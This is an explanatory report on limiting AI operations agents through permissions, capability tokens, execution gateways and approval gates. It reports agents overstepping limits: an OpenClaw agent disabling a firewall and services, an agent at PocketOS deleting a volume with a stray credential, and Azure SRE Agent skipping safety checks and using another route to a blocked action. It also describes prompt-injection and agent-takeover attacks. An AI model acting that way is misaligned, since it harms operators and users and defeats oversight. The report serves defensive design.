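The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write down what it must not do. Claude Code users can put such rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which becomes part of the model's input. The model has to interpret these rules and may give more weight to other text in its input. The rules can also be lost during a long job. When the input fills up, the surrounding software replaces older text with a summary, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

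Claude Code also has built-in controls that block an action before the agent takes it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written rules have a matching control. A word search and a language model found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A control can enforce "Never run npm publish" by recognising the command, but none matches "Never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret.

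Some of the unmatched rules are still enforceable, since Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. The search also missed about a third of the security rules, and the files were not a random sample. But developers who write a rule get no sign of whether anything will enforce it, so many probably believe they have more protection than they do.

A narrowly worded task doesn't limit what an agent can do. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that received a basic request for a security diagnosis. Each step seemed justifiable, but the agent changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the system. If it had only had permission to read the firewall's settings, it could still have made its diagnosis, but its first attempt to change them would have failed.

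### Whose identity does the agent use?

A cloud service allows or denies a request based on the rights of the principal that sent it. An agent can act under its operator's identity or its own.

Letting an agent borrow an engineer's account is convenient because nobody has to set up a new one, and the agent can never exceed the engineer's rights. But the agent gets all of those rights, including ones the task doesn't need, as Kiro did at AWS. The audit log also attributes the agent's actions to the engineer, who may not have known about them. The operator can't reserve an action for people, because the system can't distinguish the agent from the engineer.

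According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google forbids agents from using their developers' standing, human-like credentials, because one bad prompt could then bring down Google's infrastructure worldwide. Each agent has an identity that machines can distinguish from a person's, and it gets access only on demand. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents, so that systems can refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

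An agent with its own identity can become a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare stored its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

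In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. An infrastructure agent can be in the same position. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to every part of a company's file systems. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

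Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to change the bills could not give the compiler a capability to write to them.

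Cloud platforms more often send the user's identity along with the agent's. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this so that a log store can refuse any action the user couldn't take directly, such as deleting the firewall logs.

This approach has two weaknesses. The first is that an alert at 3 a.m. may start an agent when no user is present. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that ties each agent to a person who must be logged in, which can make agents unavailable for incidents after hours. Operators who want an agent to work at night have to give it some rights of its own. The second weakness is that a planted log entry has no identity to check. If an agent reads the entry while working for an administrator, the system registers only the administrator's request.

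### How AWS combines limits

AWS refuses almost every request unless a policy allows it. A policy is a list of actions that a principal may or may not take, and on which resources. Several policies can apply to an agent at once:

- The role's own policy grants permissions.
- A permissions boundary sets the most that the role can ever have. It grants nothing by itself.
- A session policy narrows one temporary session, such as a single investigation.
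- An organisation-wide policy limits every principal in a company's AWS accounts.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains how they combine. An ordinary request succeeds only if every policy that exists allows it, and a single explicit denial in any of them overrides all permissions. In symbols, where ∩ means the overlap between two sets,

effective permissions = (role ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation) − explicit denials.

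A user's boundary and policies can have no permissions in common. In one of AWS's examples, the boundary covers only storage, monitoring and servers, while the user's only policy allows creating other users, so the user can do nothing.

Suppose an operations agent's role allows it to read logs, restart services and delete volumes. Its boundary allows only the first two. AWS has opened a session for an incident in service A, with a policy that allows any action on A but none on other services. The organisation's policy allows all three actions, and no policy explicitly denies anything.

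| Request | Role | Boundary | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's logs | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Restart A | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Restart B | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | Fails |
| Delete A's volume | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Fails |

If the model tries to delete A's volume, AWS returns an error because the boundary doesn't include deletion. This happens regardless of the model's confidence or any planted log entry it has read. The agent can still read A's logs and restart A. Even if an administrator later gave the role full access, the deletion would fail because the boundary would still apply.

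Exceptions apply to resources that have their own policies, such as storage buckets and stored passwords. When a resource's policy grants access directly to a particular user or session in the same account, the boundary blocks that access only by explicitly denying it. In AWS's example, a user's boundary doesn't mention the service that stores secrets, yet the user can retrieve a secret whose own policy names him. He can't open a bucket of logs, because the boundary explicitly denies access to it.

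The boundary normally limits permissions that a resource's policy grants to a role rather than to one session. But it doesn't limit them if the policy allows every principal and then uses a condition to restrict access to that role. Organisation-wide policies still apply in all these cases, because AWS checks them before the resource's policy (AWS, 2025).

In the example, suppose service A's backups are in a bucket whose policy allows this particular session to delete files. The agent could then delete the backups, even though its boundary doesn't allow any deletion. Operators should therefore explicitly deny whatever an agent must never do.

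### Credentials that expire

AWS recommends giving agents temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. A thief then has less time to use a stolen credential, and a forgotten one soon stops working. If the token at PocketOS had expired an hour after it was created, the agent probably couldn't have used it.

Expiry does little to restrain an agent while its credential is valid, and a deletion can take only seconds, so the credential's permissions also have to be narrow. AWS suggests limiting them to certain regions, hours or networks, or to resources with a particular tag. For unusual operations, it recommends just-in-time access, which grants extra rights when the agent needs them and withdraws them afterwards.

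*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies Hardy's capabilities to individual calls. The software issues a signed token for one agent, action, resource and stated purpose. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, a transfer token can be used only once and expires after 30 seconds. An operator could issue the same kind of token for restarting service A.

Single-use tokens alone don't prevent an agent from carrying out an approved action several times. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can request a new token under the same approval. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the issuer has to keep a lasting count of how often the agent has used each approval.

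### Checking every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit the outdated result. In its example, an attacker takes over another company's scheduling component inside a support agent, and the agent keeps using its old authorisation to reach account-management functions. The Directorate recommends that a central service verify identity and permission for each request.

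The check must also cover the details of a request. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account because the request was correctly formatted.

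Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account wasn't on a list that the operator had written. It also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small, and the tool's creator ran them. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed the spending-limit check. Conventional checks can therefore have gaps too, but a programmer can fix them and test that they stay fixed.

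In infrastructure, the equivalent mistake is a "restart service" tool that accepts the name of any service. Tools that only read data need limits too. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* warns that an agent with unrestricted access to a device query could map an organisation's entire network. The paper's agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the model hallucinated having them, so the system refuses anything that a policy doesn't list.

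A permission check works only if the agent can't bypass it. *LeaseGuard* (2026) controls privileged agents' access to resources that others are using, but it covers only actions that pass through its registered connections. An agent with direct access to an administrator's command shell can bypass it.

### Separating readers, writers and backups

An investigation needs broad read access but very little write access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles for agents that read and agents that act. *LogJack* (2026), a study of prompt injection through cloud logs, argues that if a debugging agent can only read logs and look up resources, attackers can't use it to run their own code or gain further privileges.

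An agent that only reads can still do damage by leaking what it reads or by passing a false diagnosis to the agent that acts. The second risk is smaller if the acting agent accepts only a short request, such as "restart" and a service identifier, and never sees the original logs. But the request may still be wrong, so the acting agent's permissions must also be narrow.

Keeping environments separate limits the damage an agent can do when it mistakes one for another. A staging credential shouldn't work in production, so that an agent that tries it there gets an error. Likewise, the machine that runs an agent should reach only the services the agent needs, and those services should have restricted connections of their own. OpenAI's agents got online through a service whose connections weren't restricted in this way.

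Backups should be out of reach of any agent that can delete the original data. One way is to keep them in a separate cloud account that the agent's role can't access. If production systems send the backups, their credentials should let them add new backups but not overwrite or delete old ones. Audit logs need similar protection, because an agent that can change them could erase the record of its own mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents where they have no write access to logs.

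### Keeping agents from widening their own access

These limits fail if the agent can change them. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents should not be allowed to change their own privileges, and AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent's role for the same reason.

The boundary itself also needs protection. AWS gives the example of an employee, Zhang, who may create user accounts only with the company's standard boundary attached. If he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the account. A separate rule prevents him from editing or removing boundaries, including his own.

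AWS also points out that this arrangement lets Zhang create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself. An agent with Zhang's permissions could do the same and then log in as the new user. Few repairs require a new identity, so operators should usually deny agents the right to create one.

### When the default role is too broad

Many customers start with the role the vendor supplies, so an overly broad default can affect a lot of agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented such a case in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore, a service for running agents. The toolkit could automatically create a role whose permissions extended to other agents across the customer's account.

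Unit 42 showed how an attacker who controlled one agent could use these permissions to take over another's memory. The attacker downloaded the second agent's container image, the package that holds its program and settings. The image contained the identifier of the agent's memory store, which the attacker could use to read the agent's conversations with users or plant false information in them. The role also allowed the attacker to start any other agent in the account and run code through tools that might have greater rights than the agent.

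Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS agreed that the automatic roles do not follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation, but Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles. AWS advertises automatic role creation as "Instant Setup", and a team that uses it for a prototype may well keep the role in production.

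Unit 42 staged the attack itself and reports no real victims. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that find excessive permissions. But AWS confirmed the main finding in its statement. The ready-made role for AWS Ops Agent's optional directed actions, described earlier, is another very broad default.

### Policies designed for agents

Cloud permissions can stop an agent from deleting volumes, but they can't easily express a rule such as "install only a version that the operator named". Researchers have therefore developed finer policies that depend on the task and the source of the information.

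Two systems from 2025 introduced much of this approach. In Progent, a language model drafts rules about which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them. Conventional software then enforces the rules, and the model can't widen them without approval. CaMeL restricts how information can move through an agent's work, based on records of where each piece came from. More recent designs include AC4A (2026), which arranges an application's resources in a hierarchy and grants access to parts of it, and SEAgent (2026), which tracks the flow of information between agents and tools. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, SEAgent blocked attacks in which one agent misused another's privileges.

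AgentCap, the token system described above, combines several of these ideas. Before it issues a token, it checks that the operator's policy permits the action for the stated purpose, that the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and that the new right wouldn't be dangerous in combination with rights the agent already holds. It also checks the source of sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if a value appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

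Suresh and Gao tested it on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with two OpenAI models. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The last column shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Ordinary tasks lost |
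|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Suresh and Gao also tested Progent. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent, whose model-generated rules often left out legitimate values and so blocked them. More attacks also succeeded against Progent than against AgentCap. Suresh and Gao developed a rival system to Progent, so the comparison would be more convincing if someone else repeated it.

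The zeros in the table cover only a fixed set of attacks. Suresh and Gao knew the test's tools and tasks when they wrote each policy, though they didn't adjust it afterwards. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o exploited values that the policy didn't protect or text fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. Others aimed only to make the agent write something false, which AgentCap isn't designed to prevent. The AgentDojo tasks involve banking, travel and office work, so they show little about how many repairs an operations agent would fail to complete.

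Operations work may be harder for this kind of system. Checking where a value came from could stop the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted, because the name of the attacker's software would appear only in a log entry that a visitor wrote. But an agent often learns from the logs which service has failed, so a strict rule would stop it from restarting that service. The operator would have to mark some fields as trusted, such as a service identifier that the monitoring system supplies. A mistake in that marking would either block repairs or let an attacker in.

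AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refusal or other anomaly. Three in a row reduce it to

0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27,

at which point AgentCap withdraws all the agent's rights and isolates it. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy for bank transfers requires a score of at least 0.8, so after a single refusal an agent would need 79 normal actions to qualify again. That may be sensible for payments. During an outage, it could disable an agent that had merely tried to use a tool it didn't have, which is a common mistake.

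Detailed policies can also contradict themselves. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a sample customer service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because deletion required two permissions that the policy prohibited an agent from holding at the same time. Without such a program, an operator might discover the contradiction only when a repair failed.

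### When nobody can list what the agent will need

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what a task requires. This is reasonable for a nightly backup but often wrong for an investigation. A website may be slow because of a full disk, an expired certificate or a faulty network route, and the agent has to find out which. If the operator grants only the permissions needed for expected causes, the agent will fail on the unusual ones, where staff may most want its help. Granting permissions for every possible cause would remove most of the boundary's restrictions.

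One response is to base the policy on the agent's past activity. AWS offers a tool that examines this activity and proposes a policy covering only what the agent used. This works well for routine tasks but tends to leave out rare ones. An action that an agent needs once a year on average has about a 22% chance of appearing in a 90-day log. Past activity may also include actions that the agent should never have taken, so someone has to review the proposal.

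A model could instead write a new policy for each task, as in Progent. This adapts better to unusual problems, but Mellafe Zuvic objects that it is circular, because the planted text that corrupts the agent's request could also corrupt the policy meant to stop it. He would exclude all model output from the policy. Progent's approval requirement partly answers this objection, because planted text can't widen the rules later without approval, but it doesn't help if the first draft is too broad.

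Another option is to let the agent do anything except what a list forbids. This is fragile for shell commands, because the same deletion can be written in many ways. Yan cites research that found serious weaknesses in the lists that products include. A list works better at the control plane, where each operation has a fixed name, so an explicit denial of volume deletion applies however the agent phrases its request. But cloud services add new operations as they grow, and the list won't block these until someone adds them. *LeaseGuard* recommends refusing unknown operations for this reason.

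The most practical way to build a permission boundary is probably to treat reading and writing differently. An agent can have wide read access to telemetry and settings because most of the uncertainty is about where to look, but this access should exclude secrets and personal data. It can also carry out a short list of permitted repairs, such as restarting a service or adding capacity. For anything else, it asks for extra rights for that operation only, as Azure SRE Agent does at its Reader level.

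The drawback is that an unusual repair at night has to wait until someone grants the request. Staff may also grow tired of the requests and make the extra rights permanent. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after each error without first finding out whether the agent should have had that access. It also advises a quarterly review to remove rights the agent no longer needs. The agent also has to accept a refusal. If it treats an access error as another fault to repair, it may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

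## What checks stand between a proposed action and the live system?

Draining a cluster, a group of servers that work together, means sending its traffic elsewhere so that a fault in that cluster stops affecting users. Suppose three clusters share a website's traffic and each can handle 100,000 requests a minute. At night each receives 40,000. If an agent drains one, the other two receive 60,000 each, well within their capacity. At the evening peak each receives 80,000, so draining one raises the other two to 120,000 each and may bring down the whole site.

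A permission boundary can block an action during certain hours, but not in response to a sudden surge in traffic. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, point out that rolling a program back to its previous version is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving new configuration. Operators therefore need to check again that a permitted action is safe when the agent proposes it.

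### One drain request at Google

Google uses an execution gateway, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus. This conventional software receives an agent's proposed action and tests it against fixed rules, and only Actus can carry the action out. If Google's operations agent, AI Operator, investigated an alert and proposed draining a faulty cluster, Actus would test that proposal before any draining began.

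Actus gives the agent a curated list of tools for actions such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent chooses one and submits a request, and it can't write a script to make the change itself. Actus then fills in the missing details to produce a concrete plan. For a drain, the plan would name the cluster and the entry to remove from the load balancer, the system that distributes traffic.

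Actus then does a dry run, which predicts the outcome and blast radius of the change without making it. Google requires dry-run support in every tool that agents use. Actus also checks that the action targets an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action under way. For a drain, it checks that there is enough capacity elsewhere and that the action stays within a global rate limit. The capacity and rate checks apply equally to human engineers.

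A request that passes these checks may still need approval. Google's risk assessment takes into account the time of day, deployments in progress, other incidents and the error budget, which is how much a service can fail before it misses its reliability target. Agents can also consult past incidents, which Google labels by category of risk. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus withdraws the agent's authority to act alone on the request and sends the request to an engineer.

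Once the drain starts, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the drain has succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period and investigates again if the incident continues. Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or require approval for every action.

Google hasn't published its formula for the risk score. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a simple one:

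R = w_t × r(tool) + w_a × r(arguments) + w_c × r(context)

Each r is the rating for one source of risk, each w is its weight, and the action needs approval if R reaches a threshold. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.3 for the tool, 0.2 for the arguments and 0.5 for the context, and the threshold is 0.5. For draining one cluster, the tool rating is 0.5 and the arguments rating is 0.4. On a quiet night the context rating is 0.1, so R = 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.28 and the drain can proceed. At peak load the context rating is 0.9, so R rises to 0.68 and an engineer has to approve the drain.

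A sum like this can be low even when one of the risks is extreme. Restarting every server at once on that quiet night might score 0.2 for the tool, 1.0 for the arguments and 0.1 for the context. R would be only 0.31, and the restart would go ahead. The operator therefore also needs absolute rules, such as a limit on how many servers anyone can restart together.

Google doesn't say which failures each check has caught, so the table below reasons from how the checks work.

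| Check | A failure it stops | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tools | The agent writes its own destructive script | The agent picks a suitable tool for the wrong cluster |
| Concrete plan | The tool interprets a vague request too broadly | The plan is precise but rests on a wrong diagnosis |
| Dry run | The command would affect more than the agent expected | Users' apps all reconnect at once after the drain |
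| Open incident | The agent drains a cluster that nobody has reported as faulty | An outsider has caused errors to set off an alert |
| Conflict check | Two agents drain neighbouring clusters together | An engineer makes a conflicting change outside the gateway |
| Capacity check | The remaining clusters can't take the extra traffic | Traffic rises sharply just after the check |
| Risk score and downgrade | The agent takes a routine action at a bad time | The danger comes from something the score doesn't measure |
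| Verification | The agent leaves after a repair that didn't work | The repair clears the alert but damages something else |
| Emergency stop | An agent keeps repeating a harmful action | The harm is complete before anyone can react |

Verification becomes less reliable when several faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three demonstration applications with about six faults active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one of those faults. An alert may therefore stay on after a successful drain, or clear for an unrelated reason and make a useless drain look successful.

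The description of Actus is Google's own and includes no failure rate for the gateway, so readers can't tell how often harmful actions get through or how often the checks block useful ones. This gap is common, and Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence for operations agents is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for making changes.

### Microsoft's design

Microsoft changed its approach after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent described earlier. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes one failure. The agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which shuts the machine down and releases its hardware. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent's memory contained a similar case in which deallocation had been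 safe, so it went ahead.

The agent could skip the last two checks because it was responsible for running them. A gateway that runs the checks itself can treat a missing result as a refusal. Microsoft is now building a separate guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it, including whether the evidence is current. Low-risk actions with good evidence will proceed, and the rest will wait for a person's approval. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design.

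According to Mehta, the agent can currently read freely, needs approval for every change, and is not allowed to delete anything. Customers can evidently relax the approval rule, since Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes immediately.

Azure SRE Agent also has a much wider choice of actions than an agent that uses Google's gateway. Within its permissions, it can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, except deletions and commands for the service that stores secrets. It can't modify resources that an administrator has locked as read-only. The wider choice gives the agent more ways to repair an unusual fault, but the ban on deletions doesn't cover other disruptive commands, such as deallocating a machine. Microsoft also found that the agent could carry out an action blocked in one tool by a different route, and has since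 closed that gap.

### An academic test

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) tested a gateway with an even shorter list of tools. The agent can restart a service, drain its traffic, restore the traffic, cut off an unstable dependency, limit incoming requests, change capacity, or return to an earlier configuration. A small trusted program checks each plan for scope, conflicts and rate limits before carrying it out, and blocks irreversible actions unless an operator explicitly authorises them.

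Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

| Agent's tools | Harmful in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harmful in live tests on a small social network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted command line | 77% | 90% of 30 |
| Seven actions, checked by the trusted program | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| Same, with a second model reviewing each plan | 4% | 0 of 50 |

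The difference between 90% and zero is convincing even in a small test. The zeros are less certain, since a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce no harm in 50 incidents. The application had only ten services and light traffic, and Bindschaedler assumed that nobody had tampered with the telemetry. The simulation made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how damage spreads, but its 24% result still suggests that an action on the approved list can pass the fixed checks and do harm.

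Kubernetes, which runs and restarts containers automatically, restored some services in about 10 seconds without the agent, while recovery with the agent took about 23 seconds. Almost all of the delay came from the models' diagnosis and planning. The trusted program took only a tenth of a second, so an operator could add such checks without noticeably slowing an agent already in use.

### Rate limits and circuit breakers

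A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period. A sample policy in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* allows ten shell commands a minute. A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically when a measure, such as the number of failed actions in a row, passes a threshold. Google requires both for agents that work on production systems.

These controls help against runaway loops. An agent that mistakes a network fault for a server fault might restart one server after another without fixing anything. If it can restart only five an hour, it needs 40 hours to get through 200 servers, and someone will probably notice before then. But a rate limit doesn't prevent a single disastrous action, like the command that deleted PocketOS's volume. A circuit breaker that counts errors wouldn't have helped either, because the command succeeded.

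A limit on each agent also doesn't limit their total effect. Twenty agents that can each restart five servers an hour could together restart 100, which is why a global limit like Google's matters. But limits can slow the response to an emergency. If 50 servers need restarting, five an hour would take ten hours, so engineers need a way to raise the limit.

### Plan first, then apply

Infrastructure-as-code tools set up and change servers and networks to match descriptions that engineers write in text files. Terraform, a widely used example, first compares the files with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. A person or a conventional program can review this plan before Terraform applies it.

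The plan can reveal a deletion that nobody intended. For instance, some settings can't be changed on an existing database, so the tool has to destroy the database and create a new one. An agent that edits one line may not account for this, but the plan lists the database among the resources to destroy.

A plan can become outdated before the tool applies it. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. But changing a server through the cloud console doesn't update that record, so Terraform may still apply an outdated plan.

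An agent can also carry out something other than what a reviewer approved. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe three ways this can happen:

- The agent uses an approval for a test server on a production server.
- Two tasks use the same approval at the same time.
- The agent never receives confirmation that a change worked, so it makes the change again.

He and Yu's gateway ties each approval to one exact action and lets only one request use it. When they sent 32 identical requests at once, only one took effect. When they simulated a lost response, the gateway refused the second attempt. The target system was also simulated, so the tests don't show how well the gateway works with a real cloud service. Under a deliberately permissive policy, a harmful drain received a valid approval and went through.

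Plans and dry runs mainly predict a command's direct effects. A dry run can show that restarting a service will affect one container, but the services that depend on it may then time out, resend their requests and overload something else. Bindschaedler examined records from Alibaba and found that one restart would typically affect eight services, and in the worst case 177. To predict these effects, a dry run would need an accurate, current map of the connections between services. Such maps are often incomplete because companies record only a sample of requests. When Bindschaedler kept half of the records, only 46% of the connections were visible.

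### Staged rollout

Staged rollout, which Cloudflare and CrowdStrike now use for their detection data, works for an agent's changes too. An agent could apply a new setting to one server, wait, and continue only if that server stays healthy. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes the same approach for changes to Azure.

A staged rollout stops changes that quickly cause visible problems. It can miss slower problems, such as a program that gradually uses up a server's memory over several days, unless each stage lasts long enough for them to appear. During an outage, operators may not be able to wait that long.

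Staged rollout also fails if a change can bypass it. The software vendor TierZero (2025), citing Microsoft's review of an outage at its content delivery service Azure Front Door, reports that a defect in the deployment software let a faulty configuration skip validation and spread worldwide before anyone could stop it. The software that enforces a check therefore needs testing too.

### Delayed deletion

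Researchers have given agents' tools protection similar to Railway's soft delete, which leaves time to cancel a deletion. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an operations agent whose tools move a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's deletions in a staging area and can cancel them before they take effect.

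As at Railway, delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the loss in time, and it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting data. It can also interfere with a repair. Suppose an agent deletes old logs because a disk is full, but the system keeps them on the same disk for 48 hours. The deletion frees no space during that time, so the agent may delete more files.

### What rollback cannot restore

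The usual remedy for a change that has gone wrong is rollback, or returning the system to an earlier version or configuration. Rollback can also help an agent find a repair that works. Chen and colleagues built an agent that undoes each failed repair before trying another. The agent scores the system's condition from its alerts, missed service targets and unhealthy servers, and keeps a repair only if the score is no worse than before.

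On 13 test problems with GPT-4o, this agent solved nine when it undid its previous attempt before retrying, three when it retried without undoing it, and two when it had a single attempt. The test was small and the model is old, but the result suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix.

Undoing a repair doesn't undo the effect it has already had on customers. In an example from the same paper, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the agent brings it back to 15, and customers would have had worse service in between. Some actions also can't be exactly reversed, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends specifying a compensating action for each one in advance. If an agent wrongly emails customers about an outage, for example, it can only send a correction.

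An abandoned attempt can also affect the agent after a rollback. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which the server running the model kept cached data from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, this data changed a later decision even though the text was no longer in the model's input. Clearing the cache solved the problem.

Frequent releases also make a faulty change harder to undo. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to code). If a team releases ten changes a day and discovers a faulty one after two days, returning to the version before the fault removes about 20 changes, including any security fixes among them. If AI tools quadruple the pace, the same rollback removes about 80.

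Google wants to correct faults without undoing other, good changes. Engineers can put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns off only that code. Google also wants AI to write targeted fixes quickly, but a fix is itself new code, written in a hurry, and could introduce another fault. Switching off a feature flag is safer when one exists, because the system has usually run without that code before.

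### When safe actions add up to an outage

He and Yu give an example of two reasonable decisions that together cause an outage. A service runs on three servers and needs at least two. One agent asks to drain the first server and another asks to drain the second. Each request is safe when the gateway checks it, because two servers would remain. If both drains then go ahead, only one server is left.

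Tying each approval to an exact action doesn't stop two agents from interfering with each other when each does only what it has permission to do. The system built by He and Yu doesn't solve this problem, as they acknowledge. STRATUS avoids it by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which is safe but slow when several things are broken. Bindschaedler's gateway lets agents work in parallel if their actions touch different services. That is faster, but the agents can still interfere with each other if those services depend on the same database.

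A gateway could instead reserve capacity by counting a server as unavailable as soon as it approves the drain, so the second request would fail the check. If the gateway lost contact with the server, it would need to keep the reservation, because the drain might still take effect later. It would also need to know about every drain, including those engineers do by hand. Undoing one of two overlapping actions needs similar care, since *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that cancelling one agent's work must not undo another's.

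Actus's conflict check and global rate limit address the same danger, but Google doesn't explain how they handle actions that are less obviously connected. For example, one agent might drain a cluster while another cuts capacity elsewhere to save money. Both changes could pass during a quiet afternoon and leave too few servers for the evening peak. The capacity check would catch this only if it used the traffic expected over the next few hours instead of current traffic.

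## When must a person approve, and does approval work?

A gateway can test only what someone has programmed it to test. An engineer may know that the shop's biggest sale starts in an hour, or that a colleague is moving a database by hand, and would therefore reject a drain that passes every automatic check. An approval gate uses that knowledge, but it takes time and attention, so operators have to choose which actions justify one.

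### Which actions need a gate

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simple rule combines the three. A gate is worth having when

q × c × H > D.

Here q is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, and c is the share of wrong actions that the approver catches. H is the harm that remains after staff have undone what they can, so it depends on both impact and reversibility. D is the harm caused by waiting for an answer.

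Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and an approval takes ten minutes, so the cost of the delay, D, is $10,000. The agent is wrong 5% of the time and the approver catches 80% of its mistakes. If a wrong restart does $5,000 of harm, the approval gate saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200 on average, far less than D. If deleting the wrong volume does $2,000,000 of harm, the gate saves $80,000 on average and is worthwhile. But if the approver catches only 10% of mistakes, the gate on deletion saves $10,000 on average, which only equals D.

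Operators sort actions into groups beforehand because few could estimate these figures for every request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of evaluation, in which software first refuses any action on a deny list, then allows any action on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person.

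The table below applies the same reasoning to ten actions by an agent in production. The likelihoods are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Way back | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs without secrets | Low | Low | None needed, unless data leaks | No approval |
| Retry a failed job | Low | Low | Usually none needed | No approval |
| Restart one service | Short interruption | Medium | Service returns in minutes | No approval if the gateway's checks pass |
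| Quarantine a suspicious email | One late message | Medium | Release it | No approval; staff can appeal |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work | Medium | Reconnect it | Act at once, then have an analyst confirm |
| Suspend an administrator's account | Staff may lose control of systems | Medium | Needs another administrator | One approver |
| Open a firewall port | Outsiders may get in | Medium | Close it; leaked data stays leaked | One approver |
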